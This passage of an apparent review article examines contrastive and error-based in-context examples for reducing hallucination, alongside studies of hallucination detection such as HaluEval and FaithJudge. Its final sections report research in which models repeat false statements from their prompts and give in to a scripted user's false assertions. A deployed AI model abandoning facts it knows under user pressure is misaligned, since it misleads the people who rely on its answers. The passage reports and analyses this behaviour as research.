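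3. The program finds the K labeled images that look most like the new one. These become ordinary correct examples.
4. It also finds the N stored mistakes closest in meaning to the first guess.
5. The model answers again, with both sets of examples in the prompt.

Zhao and Yu call the stored questions hard negatives, a term for examples that a model tends to get wrong in a plausible way. Let I be the new image, g the first guess, and m the mistake stored with a hard negative h. The two selection formulas are:

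- correct examples = the K labeled examples x with the highest cos(E(I), E(Iₓ))
- hard negatives = the N stored examples h with the highest cos(E(g), E(mₕ))

E maps an image or a text to its embedding. As in retrieval-augmented generation, cos scales two embeddings to length 1 and compares them, so identical answers score 1.

Suppose the question is what a building is made of, and the model guesses "brick". The table uses invented two-number embeddings, with (0.6, 0.8) for "brick".

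| Stored mistake | Right answer | Embedding of the mistake | Similarity to "brick" |
|---|---|---|---|
| brick | concrete | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00 |
| stone | stucco | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| seagull | pigeon | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.48 + 0.48 = 0.00 |

With N = 2, the program would choose the images of concrete and stucco.

### A prompt with only right answers

The paper's appendix gives the prompt template. Filled in for this example and shortened, it looks like this:

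```
[new photo] Question: What is this building made of?
Here are 2 in-context examples:
[similar photo] Question: What are the walls made of? Answer: wood
[similar photo] Question: What is the house made of? Answer: concrete
Below are 2 tricky examples that were previously confused with the predicted answer:
[stored photo] Question: What is the tower made of? Answer: concrete
[stored photo] Question: What covers the wall? Answer: stucco
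Here is the original question again.
[new photo] Question: What is this building made of?
```

The word "brick" does not appear anywhere in the prompt, which leaves out both the stored mistakes and the model's first guess. The warning therefore refers to a "predicted answer" that the model can't see. By the usual definition, this is a positive-only prompt with an added warning. Its results can show whether past mistakes are useful for choosing correct examples, but not whether including wrong answers in a prompt helps.

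Liang and colleagues also use mistakes to select examples. Their method finds wrong examples and uses them as starting points to search for additional correct ones.

### Do models repeat their errors?

Matching new guesses to old mistakes makes sense only if the model repeats its errors. Zhao and Yu checked this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model. On CUB, a set of photos of 200 bird species, 94.2% of its wrong answers to new photos repeated a confusion it had made before, such as calling a song sparrow a fox sparrow. The roughly 4,800 earlier errors could cover at most 12% of the 200 × 199 = 39,800 possible confusions, so if errors were random, we would expect at most about 12% to be repeats.

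On OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge as well as the image, only 3.0% of wrong answers repeated a known pair of right and wrong answers. The answers are free-form, so the same error can take many forms. Zhao and Yu argue that these errors recur in meaning, citing an average similarity of 0.662 between a wrong answer and the right one, compared with 0.518 between a wrong answer and a random question's right answer. This shows that wrong answers tend to be similar to the right ones, but not that the model keeps making the same kind of error.

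Some of these errors are also little more than differences in wording. Zhao and Yu's examples include "kid" for "children" and "circle" for "round", which are marked wrong because the test requires an exact match. Examples that teach the model the data set's wording could raise its score without making any answer more truthful.

Fabrications can recur too. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studied invented names for Rust software packages. Many recurred across models, and 38.9% of those that appeared more than ten times clearly came from another language or system, such as "queryparser" from Python. But *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) cites an earlier study of 16 models in which 81% of the distinct invented names were each produced by only one model. A store of one model's fabrications would therefore miss most of the names that other models invent, though it might include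 the most common ones.

### What the matched mistakes added

Zhao and Yu tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without each kind of example to separate the effects of the two. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Examples in the prompt | CUB (birds) | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.83 | 33.31 |
| Correct examples | 81.18 | 43.16 |
| Correct examples and random hard negatives | 81.23 | 42.86 |
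| Correct examples and matched hard negatives | 82.55 | 47.80 |

On OK-VQA, matched hard negatives raised the score 4.6 points above that of ordinary correct examples alone. The margin of error with 5,046 questions is about 1.9 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. On birds, the gain of 1.4 points is about equal to its margin of error.

A longer prompt does not explain the gain on OK-VQA. Random hard negatives did not help, and a prompt with 32 ordinary correct examples scored 43.66%, while SMILE used only 20 examples in total. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense similarly found no improvement in text classification when they filled the prompt with examples the model had previously gotten wrong and showed only the correct labels. They chose these examples at random, without matching them to the text being classified.

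The score on OK-VQA also depended on the matching method: 47.80% for matching by meaning, 46.65% for matching by shared words, and 40.46% for exact matching, which is worse than using no hard negatives. A lack of exact matches would only remove the benefit, so it doesn't explain the drop. Exact matching may have lowered the score because a stored mistake identical to the guess always has a different right answer, so it counts against the guess even when the guess is correct.

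Across four sets of questions and four models, SMILE scored on average 3.09 points higher than CIRCLES, the best earlier method. CIRCLES looks for images that differ from the new one in a particular attribute. SMILE was also at least 3.6 times as fast. More than half of the average gain came from VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photos.

About 32% of VizWiz questions have no answer in the photo, which makes this set the most relevant to hallucination. For this set, however, SMILE also used a program that replaced the model's answer with "unanswerable" if at least half of the examples in the prompt had that as their correct answer. Zhao and Yu took the competing scores from the CIRCLES paper, which presumably did not use this rule. The gain on VizWiz is therefore weak evidence that the hard negatives help. The paper also doesn't report how often the models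 answered unanswerable questions.

### Warnings or likely answers?

Zhao and Yu think that hard negatives warn the model against its likely mistake. A simpler explanation is that they put the right answer in the prompt. If the model guesses "fox sparrow", the stored photos show birds it has mistaken for fox sparrows, such as song sparrows. Because the model often confuses the same species, these candidates may well include the right one, and the model can choose it without learning anything from the mistakes.

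One of Zhao and Yu's own experiments supports this explanation. They used only ordinary correct examples and varied which labeled photos the program could choose from. Accuracy was 82.15% with all photos, 80.34% with only photos the model had gotten wrong, and 46.12% with only photos it had gotten right. The model had never correctly identified 77 of the 200 species, so a prompt limited to its successes could not include examples of those species.

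For species with at least four photos the model had identified correctly and four it had misidentified, accuracy was 92.42% with the correctly identified photos as examples and 83.27% with the misidentified ones. The benefit of using past mistakes came from covering the right species rather than from the errors themselves.

On average, the model had gotten 9.74 of the 12 most similar photos wrong. Choosing 12 photos at random would include about 9.77 such mistakes, because the model had gotten 81% of all the labeled photos wrong. Zhao and Yu still take the 9.74 average as a sign that visual similarity finds difficult cases.

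*Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (Gao et al., 2023) tested a similar method on text classification. If a model can't decide whether the comment "I like making friends" expresses love or joy, for example, the method looks for similar comments whose true label is one of these two and keeps those where the model mistook one for the other. The prompt shows these comments with only their true labels.

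These three steps raised the average F1 score by 1.5, 2.2 and 2.6 points, respectively, over choosing examples by similarity alone. Of the chosen examples, 44.2% had the same label as the new text, compared with 30.9% for similarity alone. Gao and colleagues attribute the gain to this overlap in labels. But requiring the examples to be past mistakes usually reduced the overlap slightly while raising the average score, so mistakes may also help in ways other than supplying a likely label.

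A better control for SMILE would choose the extra examples by how close they are to the first guess, whether or not the model had gotten them wrong. If this also scored about 47.8% on OK-VQA, the examples would not need to be past mistakes.

Zhao and Yu offer attention weights, which measure how strongly the model draws on each part of its input, as evidence for their explanation. In the images they present, adding hard negatives shifted the weights from distracting areas to the feature that distinguished the right answer, and the model's answer changed from wrong to right. But they present only selected cases, without an average over the test set or a comparison with random hard negatives. The model might also give the wall more weight just because "concrete" is on its list of possible answers, even if the hard negatives don't act as a warning.

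Neither explanation suggests that the method will help much when the first guess is unrelated to the truth. Zhao and Yu acknowledge that the method can't find useful examples in this case, and that the model may need further training instead. A model that invents an answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge will often have this problem.

### Using another model's mistakes

If a model learned from its own weaknesses, another model's mistakes should help it less. Zhao and Yu tested this by exchanging the stored mistakes of five models. Across the 20 exchanges, performance rose by an average of 0.2 points on birds and fell by an average of 0.7 points on OK-VQA, where the largest drop was 2.0 points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had gained 4.6 points on OK-VQA from its own mistakes, did about as well with any other model's mistakes.

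One reason may be that models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option more often than chance. This was especially true of accurate models and models from the same developer. For writing style, however, Cho and colleagues found that giving each of two models the other's failed attempts removed the benefit.

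Someone who switches to a new model can probably keep the old store of mistakes. Building a new one took less than 15 minutes on eight graphics processors, even for the largest collection (about 20,500 questions).

### Wrong extractions as negative examples

Mo and colleagues studied information extraction, in which a model lists the names in a text or the relations between them. Their method, C-ICL, uses contrastive prompts in which each negative example contains a wrong list, a comment that it is wrong, and the right list.

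One example is the sentence "Harrington taught at Harvard University and the National War College." The wrong list includes only that Harrington worked for Harvard, and the right one adds the National War College. The prompt presents both lists as code because the experiments used CodeLlama, a model trained for programming.

The model processes each training sentence three times, and a program takes the most common result. The program keeps that result as a hard negative if it is wrong but nearly right, as measured by its F1 score. The F1 score uses the same formula as ROUGE-L, 2c / (m + n), but counts correct items instead of matching words. In the Harrington example, the model listed one item, which was correct, and the right answer has two, so the score is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) ≈ 0.67. Negatives chosen this way worked better than random ones. The ordinary correct examples are sentences similar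 to the new one.

Mo and colleagues compared C-ICL with CodeIE, an earlier method that uses no wrong examples, running both on the same version of CodeLlama. They also counted the listed names that did not appear in the text. This count approximates the number of fabrications, but it would also include slightly miscopied names.

| Data set | F1 (%), CodeIE → C-ICL | Names not in the text, CodeIE → C-ICL |
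|---|---|---|
| CoNLL03 (names) | 72.33 → 83.98 | 2,300 → 1,842 |
| ACE04 (names) | 36.21 → 47.88 | 2,303 → 2,549 |
| CoNLL04 (relations) | 29.43 → 53.27 | 492 → 273 |
| SciERC (relations) | 9.64 → 12.13 | 1,481 → 1,233 |

Fabrication fell by between 17% and 45% on three of the datasets. On ACE04, it rose by 11% even though F1 improved by almost twelve points, so accuracy and hallucination again did not improve together. The model may have listed more names, both right and wrong, but the paper does not give the totals.

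CodeIE is a separate method rather than C-ICL without the wrong examples, so the table does not show that those examples caused the change. Mo and colleagues also tested C-ICL without the wrong examples and found that F1 was lower by varying amounts, but they did not count fabrications in that test.

A model that fabricates can get the same F1 score as one that doesn't. Suppose a text contains four names. A model that lists two of them and nothing else scores 2 × 2 / (2 + 4) ≈ 0.67. A model that lists all four and invents four more also scores 2 × 4 / (8 + 4) ≈ 0.67.

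### Labeling the type of error

*LC-ICL* (You, Yan and Zhao, 2026) extended the method by labeling each wrong extraction with its type of error, such as "Missing entities" or "Spurious entities". A spurious entity is one that the model lists but the right answer does not. In one example, the model listed "secrets" as a facility. The word was in the text, but nothing there supported calling it a facility.

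The prompt contains one correct example and one labeled mistake, both chosen for their similarity to the new text. Compared with a prompt with only correct examples, it raised F1 by an average of 8.6 points over eight data sets with Llama 3.1 8B and 8.3 points with Llama 3.3 70B. You et al. say that the labels help the model avoid hallucination, but they report only F1, not a separate count of spurious items.

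The comparison also gives the contrastive prompt an unfair advantage. This prompt shows the correct extraction alongside the wrong one, so it contains two solved examples, while the positive-only prompt apparently contains just one. The smaller model scored below 1% on all five sets of relations without examples, so a second solved example could easily account for much of that model's gain.

Short labels worked better than one-sentence explanations on seven of the eight sets, by as much as 12.2 points. The exception was ADE, which has only one type of relation. You and colleagues suggest that the labels carried too little information there. Adding definitions of the labels lowered the scores. These results are consistent with Alazraki and colleagues' finding that more explanation of an error does not necessarily help.

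### How many negatives to use

A few wrong answers in a prompt seem to be enough. Mo and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed and found that as they replaced more correct examples with incorrect ones, F1 first rose and then fluctuated. They suggest that too many incorrect examples add noise and make the prompt too long. They used only 300 test sentences per data set, so some of the fluctuation may be due to chance.

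Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found a much clearer decline. Each of their prompts contained eight texts, each with the model's predicted label and the correct label. A new text followed with the model's prediction, which the model could keep or change. They varied how many of the eight predictions were wrong. The table gives the F1 scores of Llama 3.1 8B on SST-2, a set of positive and negative film reviews. The ordinary prompts used examples chosen in the same way but included only the correct labels.

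| Share of wrong predictions among the examples | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with predictions and corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| 25% | 91.2 | 90.7 |
| 50% | 90.2 | 86.3 |
| 75% | 85.2 | 40.5 |
| 100% | 86.0 | 12.9 |

A score of 12.9 is far below chance and means the model usually changed a right label to a wrong one. The label changed in all eight examples, and the model appears to have learned to change it too. Across 17 data sets and four models, the ordinary prompt was significantly better once 25% of the predictions were wrong.

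SMILE worked best with larger numbers of examples, with eight correct examples and four hard negatives for birds, and twelve and eight for OK-VQA. The exact numbers hardly mattered on OK-VQA, where any combination with at least eight of each came within 0.3 points of the best. On birds, performance peaked sharply, which may be partly luck if Zhao and Yu used the test questions to choose the numbers. These numbers are also a poor guide for contrastive prompts, because SMILE's hard negatives are shown with right answers and so don't risk teaching the model to change correct answers by default.

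## Showing true and hallucinated text to a model that must detect hallucination

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) showed ChatGPT true and false text together and asked it to detect hallucinations in finished text. ChatGPT's accuracy fell on all three tasks, and on two of them it did no better than guessing. This is only tentative evidence against contrastive examples, even though they should be most useful to a model that has to tell true text from false. The test may not have used a contrastive prompt at all, and detecting a hallucination is a different task from avoiding one while writing.

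### How ChatGPT wrote the false answers

HaluEval includes 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, 10,000 dialogues and 10,000 news articles with summaries. Each item has a true text and a hallucinated counterpart. For the questions, ChatGPT produced the counterparts in three steps:

1. It received a question, the right answer and a background passage, and wrote a false answer. The instructions described four ways to go wrong: contradicting the passage, misunderstanding the question, being too general or too specific, and drawing a conclusion that the passage does not support. The false answer could be only about five words longer than the right one.
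2. It wrote a second false answer after receiving the instructions piece by piece in a conversation.
3. It picked the better of the two false answers, and the researchers kept that one.

The instructions illustrate the first kind of error with the question of which U.S. highway is also called the Midland Trail. The right answer is U.S. Highway 60, and the false one is U.S. Highway 70. In the finished benchmark, one question asks for the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972. The right answer is "Conservative", and ChatGPT's false answer is "Labour Party".

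The prompt for the third step is contrastive because its demonstrations pair a right answer with a hallucinated one and label both. It was used to find the most convincing false answer rather than to avoid false answers.

### The effect of the contrast

In the main test, a program randomly selected either the true or the hallucinated text for each item, and the model had to say whether the selected text contained a hallucination. Li and colleagues then tried three ways to improve ChatGPT's accuracy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

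| Prompt | Questions | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.59 | 72.40 | 58.53 |
| With facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 76.83 | 73.80 | – |
| With reasoning steps | 59.58 | 71.39 | 61.21 |
| With "sample contrast" | 49.19 | 68.67 | 49.46 |

Guessing "yes" or "no" in the main test would be right 50% of the time. A model can score lower if it often fails to give a usable verdict, which may be why Alpaca, a small open model, got only 6.68% on the questions.

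If the researchers used all 10,000 items per task, each score has a margin of error of about one point. ChatGPT's results with the contrast would then be indistinguishable from guessing on questions and summaries. Its 3.7-point drop on dialogue is much smaller than its drops on those two tasks, but would still be too large to be chance.

### What the contrast prompt contained

The paper includes the plain prompts but not the contrast prompt. It says only that the researchers provided "ground-truth examples" to test whether ChatGPT could distinguish the right sample from the hallucinated one. EvalScope, a current testing tool, has only the yes-or-no test in its version of *HaluEval*.

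The plain prompts already contain labeled answers to other questions, so the "ground-truth examples" may be something else. The question prompt shows "U.S. Highway 60" with the verdict "No" (not a hallucination) and a false answer about the lengths of canals with the verdict "Yes". The dialogue prompt repeats a conversation about who directed *The Dark Knight*, once with Christopher Nolan as the answer and once with Steven Spielberg, and labels each reply. ChatGPT's accuracy was highest on dialogue, so this pair evidently did not reduce it to guessing.

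The examples could also be true answers to the same questions. But if the prompt had labeled them as true, ChatGPT could have compared each one with the answer it was judging and should have scored close to 100%.

Most likely, ChatGPT saw the true and the hallucinated text together, without labels, and had to choose between them, so random guessing would again score 50%. On this reading, the prompt made the choice harder or easier but gave the model no labeled mistake to learn from. The result would then be weak evidence about contrastive prompting. Llama 3 70B's score fell when Alazraki and colleagues had it label answers to competition problems, and that result is more relevant because the prompt did contain labeled pairs.

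### Confusing pairs or a different task?

Li and colleagues suggest that the hallucinated texts confused ChatGPT because they were so similar to the true ones. But ChatGPT did better than chance on the same hallucinated texts in the plain test. Seeing "Highway 60" beside "Highway 70" should also make it easier to notice which detail to check.

The results for dialogue also fit this explanation poorly. In 83% of the false dialogue replies, ChatGPT had followed the instruction to replace a name or other entity with a very similar one. If similarity caused the confusion, dialogue should have had a large loss, but it had the smallest.

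In theory, choosing between two answers should be easier than judging one. Suppose that a model forms an independent, noisy impression of how true each answer is, and that the noise follows a bell curve. To judge one answer, it compares the impression with a cutoff. To choose between two, it compares the impressions with each other. If the model judges a share p of single answers correctly with the best cutoff, it should choose correctly with probability

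Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(p)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ChatGPT's 62.59% on questions, this gives about 67.5%, far above the 49.19% it achieved.

The gap may have arisen because the choice introduced a new source of error, a preference for answers in one position. A model that always chose the first answer would score 50% if the answers were in random order, no matter how much it knew. The paper does not report how often ChatGPT chose each position, so this explanation is a guess.

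Some of the "hallucinated" texts may also be as good as the true ones. About half of the false answers to questions were meant to be too general or too specific, and such answers can still be true. One summarization demonstration concerns an abandoned chameleon found at Marl Park. The summary labeled as hallucinated says it was found "in a Cardiff park", and the one labeled as right says "in Cardiff Bay". The article mentions neither place. The article does say that the chameleon had to be put down, and only the "hallucinated" summary reports this, so a careful reader could prefer that summary.

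Another benchmark shows that choosing between true and hallucinated text does not confuse most models. For *UHGEval*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2023) had five models continue Chinese news stories and collected 5,141 continuations with hallucinations. They then tested eleven models on judging a single continuation and on choosing between one with hallucinations and one without. Both prompts contained three demonstrations with explanations.

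| Model | Judging one text | Choosing between two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50.02 | 49.03 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 57.42 | 55.20 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 57.38 | 60.35 |
| Qwen-14B | 50.58 | 54.74 |
| Xinyu2-70B | 55.04 | 57.93 |

Seven of the eleven models did better when choosing between two texts than when judging one, and the average gain was 1.7 points. The researchers suggest that a second text gives a model more to compare and reduces its need to recall facts. But GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in HaluEval, performed at chance in both tests, so its 49% on HaluEval's questions may partly reflect the model's own weakness.

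Newer models also differ in how they respond to pairs, at least with images. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), models had to detect AI-generated photos of faces. Adding a real photo for comparison raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.9 points but lowered the Gemini models' accuracy.

### Labeled summaries of the same article

Detectors still perform poorly without examples. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) gave six models only definitions and instructions, tested them on real conversations, and found the results unsatisfactory.

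Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, got much better results by showing the detector labeled summaries of the same source. They used 75 articles, each summarized by ten models. Human annotators had marked the unsupported passages in every summary. To judge one summary, the detector, FaithJudge, received the other nine with their annotations.

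The measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinated summaries that the detector catches and the share of faithful summaries that it accepts. Guessing scores 50%, even if one kind of summary is more common. The baseline was a standard prompt with no examples.

| Detector | No examples | Nine labeled summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 55.2 | 73.2 |
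| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6 | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 79.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 68.8 | 84.0 |

More examples made the detector catch many more hallucinations, but it also accepted slightly fewer faithful summaries. A greater overall tendency to label summaries as hallucinated therefore doesn't fully explain the gain.

These summaries are very similar, but this did not impair detection by the larger models. The labels probably helped, because if an annotator has marked a false date in one summary, the detector can recognize the same date in another. This works for ranking models on a fixed set of articles, which was the researchers' goal, but not for a new article that no one has annotated. The researchers also did not test nine summaries without labels, so some of the gain could come from seeing what other models wrote.

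### How the choice of examples changed accuracy

A detector checking new texts needs examples from other sources. In *Geometry-Aware Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Bodla, Bhatnagar and Yang (2026) compared ways to choose these examples, using HaluEval and FEVER, a set of supported and refuted claims. Every prompt included two labeled examples.

GA-ICL trains a small network on the detector's embeddings of labeled texts, without changing the detector's weights. The training is meant to bring texts with the same label closer together around a learned point, called a prototype. The method then uses the texts nearest to a prototype as demonstrations for every test item.

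The table gives accuracy on HaluEval for two of the models.

| How the two examples were chosen | Qwen3-4B, questions | Qwen3-4B, dialogue | Mistral 7B, questions | Mistral 7B, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar embeddings | 12.7 | 14.7 | 62.5 | 59.7 |
| Closest to the center of a group | 50.0 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| Most similar wording | 69.0 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 57.0 |
| Most predictable text | 74.0 | 70.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
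| GA-ICL | 70.5 | 72.0 | 62.0 | 69.6 |

The choice of examples determined whether the detector was useful. No simple way of choosing them was best throughout, and at least one simple method beat GA-ICL on questions with both smaller models. On the larger Phi-14B and Qwen3-32B, GA-ICL beat the best competing method by 1.5 to 4.2 points on every HaluEval task.

With the most similar examples, four of five models scored between 5.8% and 26.8% on questions and dialogue. Unless most of its replies were unusable, a detector that is wrong 87% of the time would be right 87% of the time if its verdicts were reversed, so it must be responding to some difference between true and hallucinated text.

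The paper does not explain these scores, but HaluEval's design may explain them. Every question has a correct answer and a hallucinated one. If both were available as examples, the closest match to a question answered "Highway 60" would be the same question answered "Highway 70", which has the opposite label. A model that copied the label of the closest example would almost always be wrong.

The results on FEVER support this. Its examples came from a separate set of claims, and the same five models scored between 64.1% and 73.8% with the most similar ones. The summarization results fit less well. Articles in HaluEval also have two summaries with opposite labels, but four of the five models scored between 50.0% and 53.4% on them. Perhaps the models were less likely to copy a label when the texts were long.

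The study has no results without examples, so it cannot show whether labeled examples help. It also does not report whether the two demonstrations had opposite labels, so some prompts may have contained only true examples or only hallucinated ones. Bodla and colleagues adjusted GA-ICL's settings after seeing some of the results. Mistral 7B scored 62.0% on questions with a tuned setting and 53.0% with the default.

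### From detecting to avoiding

A model can be good at writing accurate text and bad at detecting errors, or the reverse. In *UHGEval*, Aquila-34B did no better than chance at judging single continuations, but 34.4% of the keywords in its own continuations also appeared in the rest of the real article, the highest share of any model. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was the best at judging single continuations, but its share was 28.5%. The comparison is limited because keyword overlap is a rough measure of accuracy and the GPT models probably had little Chinese text in their training data.

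A detector used as a filter can still reduce the number of hallucinations that reach readers. With o3-mini, FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries (81%) and accepted 176 of 203 faithful ones (87%). If 20 of 100 new summaries contained a hallucination and the detector performed equally well on the new set, it would withhold about 27 summaries, 11 of them faithful. About four of the remaining 73 would contain a hallucination, so the rate would fall from 20% to about 5%.

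ChatGPT was 62.59% accurate on HaluEval's questions. At that accuracy, the same filter would withhold 42 texts and lower the rate only to 13%, assuming it judged true and false texts equally well.

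## When models copy the wrong examples

A contrastive prompt contains false statements, and language models tend to repeat what is in their prompts. If the label "Incorrect answer" does not fully offset this tendency, the prompt can cause the errors it was meant to prevent. Experiments show that copying is common and that a warning can reduce it, but not reliably.

### Why a false statement can spread

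In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured how a short text before a question changes the probability of each possible next word. Putting "Japan is in Asia" before "Greece is located on the continent of" made "Asia" more likely. Even a single random word, such as "Promotion", became more likely to come next when placed before the question. Such words usually start with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and this could rise by a factor of 10 to 100.

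False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. "Japan is in Africa" did more to make a model answer "Africa" for Greece than "Japan is in Asia" did to make it answer "Asia". This is a concern for contrastive prompts because their wrong answers usually come from questions other than the one being asked.

*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) measures how often such statements lead to wrong answers. It puts an unlabeled statement before a question such as "Which country is Tokyo in?" The statement is either true and about another subject ("Paris is part of France") or false and about the same subject ("Tokyo is part of France"). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four models, all trained to follow instructions except the base model.

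| Model | No statement | True, other subject | False, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |

The three instruction-trained models, which are more like ordinary chatbots, lost an average of 4 points with the true statement and 17 with the false one.

Larger models may not be safer. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) found in *Better and Worse with Scale* that the largest models in an older family resisted false statements about four times as well as the smallest, but were twice as prone to copying random words. In the newer families Liu and Chu tested, larger models were slightly more likely to repeat a false statement.

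### Wrong labels presented as correct

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied how models respond to incorrect demonstrations. In their simplest task, the model sorts words into plants, animals and sports. A misleading prompt might contain "tomato: sport", "garlic: sport" and "kale: sport" before asking about "beet". Each category kept the same wrong label throughout a prompt. These prompts were not contrastive, because nothing marked the labels as errors. The study shows what a model may do with the incorrect examples in a contrastive prompt if it ignores the warning that they are wrong.

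The main experiment used 14 sets of real texts, such as film reviews and news articles, with up to 40 demonstrations per prompt. On most sets, wrong labels did more harm as the number of demonstrations grew. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, was right 65.5% of the time when the labels were all correct and 37.4% when they were all wrong. The 28-point gap shrank to 15 points with random labels and to 12 when half of the labels were correct.

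GPT-J was copying the wrong examples, not just making more random errors. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the wrong label implied by the prompt about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as with none.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the last one produces the probabilities for the next word. To find where the copying happened, Halawi and colleagues applied this final step to the output of each earlier layer and checked which answer was most probable at that point.

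In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, prompts with correct and incorrect labels led to similar accuracy until about halfway through the model. On all but two datasets, the accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14. After that, accuracy tended to rise with correct labels and fall with incorrect ones. Stopping at layer 16 raised GPT-J's accuracy with incorrect labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered its accuracy with correct labels by only 1.5 points. The same intervention improved GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX by less than three points.

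Attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the current one, turned out to be partly responsible. The researchers looked for heads that find similar earlier examples and draw on their labels. They gave each head the score

attention to labels of the same category − (attention to labels of other categories) / (number of labels − 1).

Suppose that at "beet", a head puts 60% of its attention on the labels after vegetables and a total of 10% on the labels after animals and sports. With three possible labels, its score is 0.60 − 0.10/2 = 0.55. A head that attended equally to all three categories would score 0.

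The researchers turned off the five attention heads in GPT-J with the highest scores, about 1% of the total. This reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with wrong labels by an average of 38.9%, with little loss of accuracy when the labels were correct. Turning off five random heads barely reduced the gap. When half of the labels were correct, which is closer to a contrastive prompt, turning off the top five heads reduced the gap by only 15%.

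Liu and Chu got a similar result with true statements. A statement in the prompt made its own words about 7.5 times as likely to appear in the reply, on average, and turning off 2% to 4% of the heads lowered this to about three times. Both interventions require access to the model's internals, so someone who can only change the prompt can't use them.

Halawi and colleagues tested whether 40 consistent examples simply teach a model to use the labels in a new way, in which case following them would not be a mistake. They replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with the arbitrary labels "A" and "B". The middle layers still favored the true label more often than chance with the real words, but not with the arbitrary ones, so the meaning of the labels mattered and the model had not just learned a new naming rule.

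### Helpful and harmful prompts on TruthfulQA

False examples can also affect answers on unrelated topics. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested several prompts on GPT-3, a 2020 model that was not trained to follow instructions. The default prompt had six trivia questions with sensible answers, including "I have no comment" for the square root of a banana. The helpful prompt added an instruction to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The harmful prompt instead had three questions answered in the style of a conspiracy theorist, and again nothing marked the answers as false.

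| Prompt | True (%) | Informative (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
| None | 28.9 | 94.0 | 23.4 |
| Default | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| Harmful | 12.5 | 97.7 | 10.9 |

With the harmful prompt, GPT-3 blamed the sweetener aspartame for conditions including cancer, diabetes and autism, but with the helpful prompt it answered that aspartame is not known to cause any health problems. None of the harmful examples mentioned sweeteners, so the model had apparently picked up a general style of answering.

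The harmful prompt also had fewer examples and none of abstaining, which may explain part of the difference. The default prompt's score is too low because Lin and colleagues had removed questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly with it. This filtering does not explain the harm, because the harmful prompt also did worse on the 380 questions they had not filtered this way. On those questions, the average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.284 with the default prompt and 0.157 with the harmful one.

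The helpful prompt roughly halved the share of false answers, from 79.6% to 41.9%. But almost all of this improvement came from uninformative replies. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose by only 3.2 points, within the margin of error of about 4 points. The default prompt used the same examples, so the change must have come from the added instruction.

### False claims in a conversation

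Current models also repeat false claims, even about facts they know. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, chose questions that a model answered correctly when they were worded in two different ways. A scripted user then contradicted the model, asserted a false answer, insisted on it and finally cited an authority. Llama 3.2 3B gave in on 300 of 313 questions, and the larger Qwen 3.5 9B on 159 of 287.

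The researchers then repeated the question with different parts of the conversation left in the prompt. These are the results for 46 cases in which Llama had given in:

| Earlier conversation in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All of it | 16 |
| Only the original question and correct answer | 32 |
| Only the question and a neutral acknowledgment | 42 |
| None | 41 |

Llama could still recall most of the facts, but the conversation interfered with its answers. Telling it to ignore the false claim was not enough. In an earlier run, the last message asked Llama to answer from its own knowledge, "disregarding any prior claims", and it got only 7 of the 46 right. For the Qwen and DeepSeek models, the differences between the full conversation and the neutral one were too small to rule out chance.

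Many of these failures were abstentions or hedged answers, not hallucinations. In the earlier run, five models gave 126 replies, of which 58 were not correct. The models abstained or hedged in 36 of those 58 and repeated the false answer in 20.

The same study includes a test similar to adding a label. Dutta and colleagues took 167 conversations in which Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen 3.5 4B had given in, and either kept the false claim as an assertion or presented it as an unverified quotation. The models gave the false answer 70 times with the assertion and 13 times with the quotation, and the difference was particularly large for Llama. But the quotation both added a warning and removed the endorsement of the claim, so the effect of the warning alone is unknown.

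Putting the truth next to a false claim helped less. In another test, the user's false correction came with a verified passage contradicting it, and the models got only 24 of 115 questions right. By a more lenient automatic measure, they got 33 right with the passage and 7 without it. A contrastive pair has the advantage of labeling the right answer as correct, whereas in this test the user endorsed the wrong one.

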